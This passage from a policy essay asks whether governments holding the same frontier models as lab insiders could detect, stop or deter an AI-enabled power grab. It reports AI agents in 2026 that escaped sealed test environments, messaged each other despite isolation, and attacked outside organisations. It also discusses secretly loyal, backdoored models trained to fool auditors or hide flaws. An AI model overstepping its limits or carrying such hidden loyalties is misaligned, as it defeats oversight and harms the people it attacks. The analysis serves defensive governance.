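*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*m*.

If each model has a 40% chance of missing the loyalty (*q*) and there is no shared blind spot, three models all miss it about 6% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that the models share a blind spot that hides the loyalty (*c*), all three miss it about 25% of the time, and adding more models cannot bring that below 20%.

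Overlap in training is the most likely reason for models from different labs to share a blind spot. Labs might train on the same data, start from the same open-weight model, or use one company's model to generate training data for another. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which models picked up traits from other models' output even though the data looked innocuous, so a loyalty might spread between models that seem unrelated.

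The auditors' tools can also share an origin. Anthropic researchers helped create AuditBench, which used a Claude model as its investigating agent. Lamerton and Roger used one Claude model to read training data and another to judge whether conversations showed the loyalty. Nothing suggests that this distorted their results. But if Anthropic's executives were ever the suspects, investigators would need tools that did not rely on Claude, and it would be sensible to build them beforehand.

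Cross-checking also becomes less reliable when one lab is far ahead. In these experiments, the AI investigators were more recent than the models they examined. A government checking a breakaway lab would be using older, weaker models to examine newer ones. Forethought fears that such a lab could become both the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only organisation with enough expertise to vet them. A weaker model could still read training data or detect an unexplained computing job, but it would probably fail where the evidence was too sophisticated for it to analyse, such as a flaw hidden in a new kind of training method.

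If a government merged the leading labs into one national project, there might be no independent model of comparable strength left to do the checking. Investigators could still use pre-merger, open-weight and foreign models, but these would fall further behind each year. This is a strong argument against such a merger for anyone relying on detection.

Even with several strong labs, a rival has its own interests. Its model could hide evidence if its leaders are part of the same plot, or invent evidence if they want to see a competitor in trouble. The agency should therefore treat a model's report as a lead and require evidence that people can verify for themselves, such as a planted training example, an altered file or the record of a particular request.

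### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Nobody has yet tried to detect an insider power grab, but AI agents broke into outside organisations several times in 2026, and we can learn from how people found out. No one, including executives, had told the agents to break in, and the companies had reasons to investigate.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR and Redwood Research then documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged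 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Another intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government in September. In a similar case, Anthropic's models got out of test environments that were meant to be sealed and into the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests dated back to April.

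There may have been many more such cases. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested this allegation from the lawsuit.

These cases suggest that victims and logs matter more to discovery than testing does. Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it, but the explanation was in OpenAI's records of what its agents had done. A government with its own copy of the model might have spotted the intrusion into its files sooner by having AI read its network records. But it could not have reconstructed the messages among 1,200 agents without records that only OpenAI had.

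Once investigators have such records, AI can greatly speed up the review. A person who read one of those 70,000 messages and files every minute would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. A group of AI agents could do a first pass in hours. Investigators would need only a competent model that they trust for this job, not the insiders' best one.

The delays are harder to generalize to a real plot. They might be shorter, because an attempt to seize power would affect more people and attract more attention than a few opened files. But in 2026 the lab's leaders were on the investigators' side. In a power grab, they would control the logs and could delete or alter them, and nobody would tell the government. To be useful against insiders, the logs have to be copied somewhere the insiders cannot reach as the agents work, before anyone suspects a crime.

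The timing of official tests is another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in the model's development. The American scheme for testing models shortly before release would have the same problem with a loyalty an insider planted during training.

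### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This arrangement addresses several weaknesses of borrowing a finished model, although the evaluators are not government officials.

Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design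 of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest of three access levels and needs approval to publish. Accenture is also an evaluator, although it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued against giving this role to firms that do other significant business with the lab.

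On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

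On paper, this access is better for detection than what the public terms of the US government's testing scheme provide. The experiments suggest that training data is among the best places to look for a loyalty, and evaluators at OpenAI can read at least part of it. They can also examine unreleased models.

Contact with staff is much more restricted. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who can talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards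 yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

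These restrictions are an inconvenience for ordinary safety research but a serious flaw for finding an insider plot, because an employee who suspected an executive would have to approach the evaluators through the company that the executive runs. Staff may already be nervous about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees says former colleagues have told him that they are afraid to speak.

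The evaluators are also mostly looking for a different problem. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to OpenAI's chief executive might be doing what one of its developers intended. Some of the same methods would apply, since Apollo will check whether training encouraged models to subvert controls and whether monitoring would reveal their reasoning. But Apollo would also need to find out who had changed the training data or started an unusual job, and on whose orders, which is closer to investigating fraud than to testing a model.

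In an investigation of this kind, a government prosecutor with a court order can demand the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot see, question employees without their managers' approval, and protect those who cooperate. Evaluators who already know the lab's systems could tell the prosecutor which records to ask for, but their contracts would have to let them report a suspected crime to the authorities without first warning the company.

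## Matching: where equal capability would stop an attempt and where it would not

A prosecutor needs time to get a court order and question witnesses, and insiders who sensed an investigation might act before it finished. The government would then have to stop an attempt already under way. The defence premise assumes it could do so with AI as good as the insiders' own. To test this, suppose officials receive the insiders' model on the day the insiders do, with the same permissions and enough chips to run it. The arrangements of 2026 fall well short of that, but supposing it lets us ask whether equal AI would be enough. The answer varies, because some contests depend mainly on thinking, while others depend on factories, audiences or a head start.

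### What defenders did with early access to cyber models

An insider with the best hacking model might read the government's messages, cut its communications or take over its drones. Officials with the same model could search their own systems for the flaws such an attack would exploit and fix them first. Software companies tried this kind of defence on a large scale in 2026.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Cisco and Cloudflare. It committed $100 million to the scheme, called Project Glasswing. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that these defenders got a head start only because one company chose to give them one. In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

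The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies patching their own code were quicker, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with another Anthropic tool.

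By November the backlog was much larger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a count by the security company VulnCheck, says Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger and marked 217 as fixed. In the two months before, the findings had risen by nearly 12,000 and the fixes by 15. The ledger must leave out many repairs, since Mozilla alone made more than 217. Many of the findings also aren't real problems. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

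The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic will not release the details (Schneier 2026, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right, insiders gain less from having such a model to themselves, and a government could do much of its defensive work with public models.

OpenAI also treats defenders differently from the public. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would widen access and loosen those safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

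The NSA may have used Mythos mainly for attack. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays reports from early June that the agency was using the model to look for flaws in Chinese networks, presumably for future operations. The NSA also defends American government networks, and the two jobs can conflict. When it finds a flaw in software that both countries use, it can have it repaired or keep it secret to use in attacks. Insiders with the same model would probably find that flaw too, and could use it against the United States. A government that gives the model to an agency with both jobs therefore needs a rule about which flaws the agency must report.

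### Why speed of repair matters more than equal skill

Suppose a government system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find 80 of them. The defender misses a fifth of the attacker's 80, so even if it repairs everything it finds, the attacker still has 16 flaws to use. If the defender finds 95 instead, the attacker has 4. If both sides find the same 80 and the defender repairs them first, the attacker has none.

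The defender may not have time to repair everything. Let *N* be the number of flaws, *a* the share that the attacker finds, *d* the share that the defender finds, and *r* the share of its own findings that the defender repairs before the attack. If the searches are independent, the attacker can still use

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *r*)

flaws. The table uses the same system of 100 flaws, with an attacker who always finds 80.

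| What the defender finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half in time | Usable flaws if it repairs all in time |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, independently | 48 | 16 |
| 95%, independently | 42 | 4 |
| The same 80 as the attacker | 40 | 0 |

If a defender repairs only half the flaws it finds, raising its skill from 80% to 95% removes just 6 more of the attacker's options. Keeping its skill at 80% but repairing all of them in time removes 32 more. Equal skill alone favours the attacker, who may need only one flaw that the defender has missed or not yet repaired.

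The overlap between the two searches matters for a similar reason. If both sides run the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and evidence from 2026 suggests that AI searches overlap. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, has several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned of this, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to make it too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

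Overlap helps a defender that repairs quickly, because its list of flaws then covers most of the attacker's. This is a reason to give the government the insiders' exact model instead of an equally good one from another lab. A rival lab's model is safer for detection, so a government that wants to do both repair and detection needs more than one model. Insiders could also reduce the overlap on purpose by planting a secret loyalty that made the government's copy ignore certain flaws. The 16 that remained would then be ones the insiders had chosen.

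Repairs in 2026 were often too slow for this defence. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), an espionage group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix. A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so systems without it become easier targets. Google found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new fix into a working attack.

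Secrecy does not reliably give defenders more time. Hackaday reports that in October and November, details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, two of the most common programming platforms, leaked before the agreed date, and the developers had to rush out fixes.

A government can move faster on its own systems. When attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw in November, the cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. But the number of patches is growing. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with about 100 a month the year before. An agency that can install one urgent patch in three days may not be able to install hundreds in that time.

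Project Glasswing gave defenders the model before most criminals had anything like it. In an insider power grab, the likely attackers have it first, so they could collect flaws before the government's copy arrives. They might already have a collection, because a lab that searches the world's software on behalf of defenders builds up a list of unrepaired flaws that its leaders may be able to read. More than 30,000 of the findings Anthropic counts have not reached its public ledger, though many will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, and nothing suggests that anyone has misused them. If the lab had to send each finding straight to the agencies that use the software, its leaders would have less of an advantage.

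The work also starts again with each new model. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 10 November, is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The next model will be able to find some of the flaws that both sides missed last spring, and the insiders can start searching with it while it is still internal.

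### From one flaw to control of a network

An attacker who gets through one flaw still has to move from computer to computer, collect passwords and take control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

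A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a later version of the same model can change the results noticeably. A government with the April version would have had a model with the same name that succeeded half as often on the first attack.

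By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of the attack, and open-weight models were about seven months behind on this kind of test, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

All of these results come from networks that nobody was defending. The model starts with access to the network, no staff are looking for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. We can therefore learn a lot about the attacker from these tests, but very little about who would win if both sides had the same model.

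An active defender might greatly reduce an attacker's chance of finishing. As a rough calculation, if all 32 steps are equally hard and the attacker gets one try at each, finishing 60% of the time means passing each step about 98.4% of the time. If defenders lower that to 90%, the attacker finishes only about 3% of the time (0.9^32). The true drop would be smaller because real attackers can retry or take another route. But defenders can stop most long attacks without being good at stopping any particular step. AI could help by watching every machine around the clock and disconnecting those that behave oddly.

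The security company Irregular found a similar limit when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in all of the company's short tests of network attack but in only 52% of its tests of evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could endanger real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A state that hardens its most important military and communications networks might therefore hold off today's best models even without using one itself. Old systems that officials cannot easily repair or replace would remain exposed, and the government's copy of the model could do little to protect them beyond warning officials.

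### Weapons and production

With advanced AI, insiders could design new drones, write the software that controls them and plan a factory to make them. A government with the same model could produce the same designs and look for countermeasures, but it could not use those designs to defend a parliament until somebody had built the weapons. If neither side has better AI, the state should win using the army, arms factories and inspection powers it already has.

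The government might lose that advantage if insiders could build a force quickly and without witnesses. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price a company might staff a factory almost entirely with robots, although the robots would first have to become far more capable.

Suppose a hidden factory makes 100 drones in its first month and doubles its output every month. After *n* months it has made

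100 × (2^*n* − 1)

drones. That is 12,700 after seven months and 102,300 after ten. Suppose also that the army has 100,000 comparable drones. Inspectors who find the factory in the seventh month give the army a nearly eightfold advantage. If they come three months later, the insiders already have slightly more drones than the army, and they built half of them in the final month.

Having the same model would not help the government much at that point. If it copied the design in month seven and started an identical factory, its monthly output would stay at 1/128 of the insiders' for as long as both kept doubling. The government would do much better to seize the insiders' factory, or to have sent inspectors earlier. Any competent model could help inspectors look for an undeclared factory by searching records of electricity use and purchases of motors, chips and explosives.

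Inspection fails if production grows so fast that a harmless-looking site can build a serious force between two visits. It is also less effective against weapons that plotters need only in small numbers, such as drones that target a few dozen officials. Comparing the insiders' force with the whole army may be too optimistic, since a few battalions can be enough for a coup. A better model could not make hesitant soldiers act, and a delay of one day would make most of the state's advantage irrelevant.

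### Persuasion

Insiders could also use AI to sway the public or convince a few officers not to intervene. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford University, AISI and other institutions, first released in June 2026. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

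In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group fell short of AI.

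| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted how much people's views changed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

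In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3%.

Five to 10 months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Someone running a slow political campaign would therefore have to keep talking to the same voters, but the fading might not matter in a coup, where the plotters may only need people to stay at home for a few days.

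It seems plausible that two equally persuasive AI systems would cancel each other out if everyone heard both sides equally. Hackenburg and colleagues did not have two AI systems compete for the same person, so their results don't directly show this. In practice, one side may reach far more people. Insiders at a lab with a popular chatbot start with a large audience that the government lacks. Suppose a conversation with either side's AI moves support by 10 points, and the insiders' AI talks to 60% of voters while the government's talks to 10%. If the effects add up, the insiders gain 6 points and the government gains 1, a net shift of 5 points toward the insiders.

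The lab also has an advantage as the supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides of a contest can use the best systems, the companies that build those systems could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A last-minute change to the lab's model wouldn't affect a government running its own copy of the weights, but citizens would still be talking to the lab's version.

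Telling the truth also gives officials no automatic advantage, since people in the experiments could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. A government that responded with its own mass persuasion would be using a tool that many citizens don't want it to have. Giving journalists, opposition parties and rival companies equally capable AI is probably a better remedy, because insiders would find it harder to drown out many independent voices than one ministry.

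The experiments used text conversations between strangers with little at stake, whereas a general asked to join a plot would risk prison and would probably listen most to colleagues he already trusted. The slowed-down AI did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that AI's advantage might shrink in spoken conversation, though the study did not test this.

### Political strategy

Skill at political strategy is harder to measure because nobody can repeat a constitutional crisis under controlled conditions. Insiders might ask their model which officials to win over, which emergency powers to invoke and in what order. Forethought adds that AI could search constitutional safeguards for legal weaknesses, much as it searches software for flaws.

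The government could ask its copy of the model the questions the insiders would ask, then close the routes it suggests. Here too the overlap would help, because the same model is likely to give both sides similar plans. But laws take longer to fix than software. If a legislature needs six months to amend an emergency statute, officials may know exactly how the plotters will use it and still be unable to stop them in time.

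The insiders also have information that the government's copy of the model lacks, such as which general has already agreed to help. The same model will give better advice to the side that can tell it more. Evidence from inside the lab, or laws that leave less room for interpretation, could therefore help the government more than a stronger model would.

### AI research and leads that grow

If insiders use a model to hack or persuade, the government can use the same model against them, but its copy goes out of date if they use the model to build a better one. An agency that uses its copy only for defence builds no successor, so the two sides may no longer be equally capable by the time the insiders finish their next training run.

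Even a government with its own research programme and as many chips could fall behind. Let *A* be the ability of a side's best model, and let *k* be a constant. If research speed rises in proportion to ability, then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*,

and a 10% lead stays a 10% lead. But if better models also make each further doubling quicker, growth might instead follow

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*².

In this case 1/*A* falls at the same constant rate for both sides, so the difference between their values of 1/*A* never changes. Suppose the insiders start at 1.1 and the government at 1.

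| Government's model | Insiders' model at the same moment | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 110 | 11 times |

The lead hardly changes at first, then grows enormously in a short time. The equation is an extreme assumption because it leaves out experiments that take a fixed time and ideas that become harder to find, either of which would slow the leader down. But it shows why a gap that looks harmless in tests this year could become decisive later, even if the government does nothing wrong.

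The record of 2026 does not show leads growing like this, and between OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, the lead changed hands. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) observed that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.6 Sol later did better than Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's narrower hacking tasks, according to The Decoder.

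AI progress in cyber skills shows some signs of accelerating. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. AISI does not know whether they represent a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. Faster progress across the industry would widen one lab's lead only if that lab kept its best research models to itself.

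If that happened, the government could keep up by receiving every new internal model on the day the insiders do, because the insiders' research would then improve the government's models too. This would fail as soon as the insiders hid a model. Officials could instead limit how fast the insiders move, for example by controlling how many chips they may use for research. Rival labs with access to the same research models could also keep the leader from getting far ahead, and unlike most agencies, they already have the chips and staff to use those models.

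The last table sorts the capabilities by how much parity would help the government, assuming it has the insiders' exact model from the first day.

| Capability | Value of parity | What else the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in systems that the state can patch quickly | Parity suffices if repairs come before the attack | Staff who can check and install repairs within days |
| Attacks on old or widely shared software | Parity helps | Suppliers who repair quickly, people watching the networks, and backups |
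| Weapons design | Parity helps | Time to build countermeasures |
| Weapons production | Parity is beside the point | Frequent inspections, factories, and forces that will act |
| Mass persuasion | Parity helps | Independent voices with a comparable audience |
| Political strategy | Parity helps | Evidence of the plan, and laws with few gaps |
| AI research | Parity on one date is beside the point, but continuous parity helps | Every new internal model, or limits on the insiders' chips |

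## Deterrence: whether insiders would hold back if they knew the government had the same models

Giving the government the same models might deter insiders from attempting a power grab, even where it would not reliably stop one. Whether it does depends on how likely insiders think they are to succeed, how much they want to win, and what they expect to happen if they fail.

### When an attempt looks worth the risk

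Let *p* be an insider's own estimate of the chance of success, *V* the value they place on winning, and *L* what they would lose by failing. If doing nothing counts as zero, an attempt pays when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure how much a would-be ruler wants power. If *V* is 10 and *L* is 5, the threshold is 5/15, or one third. If the government's access to the same models cuts the insider's estimate, *p*, from 0.6 to 0.25, the insider would no longer make the attempt. But if *V* is 50, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and the insider would still go ahead at 0.25. To deter the insider, the government would then have to cut *p* below about 0.09 or more than triple *L*.

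AI could make a successful coup unusually rewarding. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Coup leaders who relied on AI instead of human supporters would face less of that pressure, and Forethought warns that they might stay in power indefinitely.

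Lab executives also have a lot to lose, since they seem to have fairly comfortable lives, as Daniel Filan remarks in his interview with Davidson. Filan also suggests that an executive who planted a secret loyalty should worry that the model was deceiving them too and would keep the power for itself. Davidson doubts that this would deter many plotters, because the lab could have much better tests than the outside auditors it had trained the model to fool. He agrees, though, that a plotter would want to spread the model through the army faster than competitors spread theirs, and that fear of hidden goals might make an executive hesitate.

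The deterrence model assumes that insiders accurately estimate their chances of success. An executive who puts the probability of success at 0.5 when it is really 0.25 may attempt a power grab and fail.

### What insiders would have to believe about the government

Having the same models does not lower an insider's estimate of success by itself. The insider must also expect officials to detect the plot in time, to act on what they find, and to succeed when they act. Let *d*, *r* and *e* be the insider's estimates of those three chances, each assuming that the previous step has happened. If the attempt would succeed with probability 0.6 when nobody interfered, its chance of success becomes

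*p* = 0.6 × (1 − *d* × *r* × *e*).

The table uses the threshold of one third from the first example.

| Detection (*d*) | Officials act (*r*) | Action works (*e*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.39 | No |

Better models mainly improve detection and the chance that countermeasures work. They do much less to make officials willing to act, and in the second row, doubt about that willingness is alone enough to make a power grab worth attempting.

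To be deterred, insiders also have to know that the government has the same models. Suppose an insider expects a 25% chance of success if the government has them and a 60% chance if it does not. The insider's overall estimate of success falls below one third only if they are more than about 76% sure that the government has the models.

Keeping the framework for access under Executive Order 14409 unpublished therefore weakens deterrence, though perhaps less than it seems to. The order told agencies to design the framework with the labs, so executives at participating labs probably know its terms. They certainly know which models their own lab has handed over. They may not know how many copies the agencies can run or whether investigators have a rival lab's model to check their own lab's model. Legislators, military officers and journalists know much less, and their expectations could matter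 just as much once an attempted power grab begins.

Publishing the framework would deter insiders only if its terms were strong. If it gives agencies little more than a few weeks of testing, insiders who read it would learn that they had little to fear. A government with working access could announce that it has the models and that no lab can withdraw them, and name the officials who would respond to a plot. It could still keep its detection methods secret, since a plotter who knew the tests could train a model to pass them.

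Davidson also suggests that labs send a copy of each model's weights to a secure site, where the lab could not delete it. This would deter insiders even if today's tests are poor, because a loyalty that nobody can find this year might be easy to find in five years with better methods. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding it each year, its chance of staying hidden for five years would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Even a plot that was otherwise certain to succeed would then have a chance of success just below the one-third threshold. The site would need storage and a way to confirm that the copies were genuine, but not the chips to run millions of agents. Storing the weights would do little against a plot that needed only a few months, because the discovery would come too late.

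### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Most plots have also depended on people outside the original group. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game everyone has an incentive to do what they expect others to do. Officers don't want to fight their own colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they back whoever they think will win.

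Small changes in expectations can therefore decide the outcome. In a hypothetical group of ten commanders, the first will join a coup alone, the second will join once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all ten end up joining. But if the second commander hears that the government's AI is as good as the plotters' and waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first commander and the coup collapses, even though the other nine have the same views as before.

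The Soviet coup of 1991 worked somewhat like this. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, summarises Singh's account. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

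Plotters can use the same effect. Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A tenth of the army might be enough for the coup to succeed if the rest are unsure what their colleagues think.

A government could use models equal to the lab's to expose forged messages and keep its own communications open. The models would be a stronger deterrent if officers knew about them beforehand. A minister who revealed on the day of a coup that a secret unit had AI as good as the lab's might seem to be bluffing.

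Orbach thinks Singh underrates civilians and ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out coups before 1950. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, but the president answered through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that a respected leader or a crowd can quickly change what officers expect, though they don't refute the idea that officers follow their expectations.

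Coups may be rare in established democracies for reasons besides soldiers' loyalty. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh suggests that these governments may have more legitimacy, or that their institutions may catch plots early. Either would discourage lab insiders in the United States, whatever models the government had.

However, this protection depends on people's fear of being on the losing side, which an automated force would not have. Davidson thinks 10% of such a force could be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Public knowledge of the government's models would not deter the machines, so it would have to deter the insiders themselves.

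### What happened when rulers set up rival forces

The closest historical parallel to giving the government its own models is counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up several security forces, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a militarised police force, so that each can block a coup by another. Political scientist Erica De Bruin said in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that such a force must report to the regime separately from the army and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

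In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined 16 case studies with data on security forces in many countries over time. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

That weakens the case for deterrence because, in the decision model's terms, rulers had lowered *p* and plotters kept trying. The plotters may have misjudged their chances or valued the prize so highly that lower odds did not matter. The new force may also have given them a grievance, since soldiers may resent competitors for money and status.

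According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also acknowledges that she cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers who already expect a coup may be more likely to create a new force.

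Other researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Jerg Gutmann, an economist who reviewed the book, says his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Jonathan Powell concluded in his dissertation that coup-proofing, a broader set of measures that includes counterbalancing, does prevent coups.

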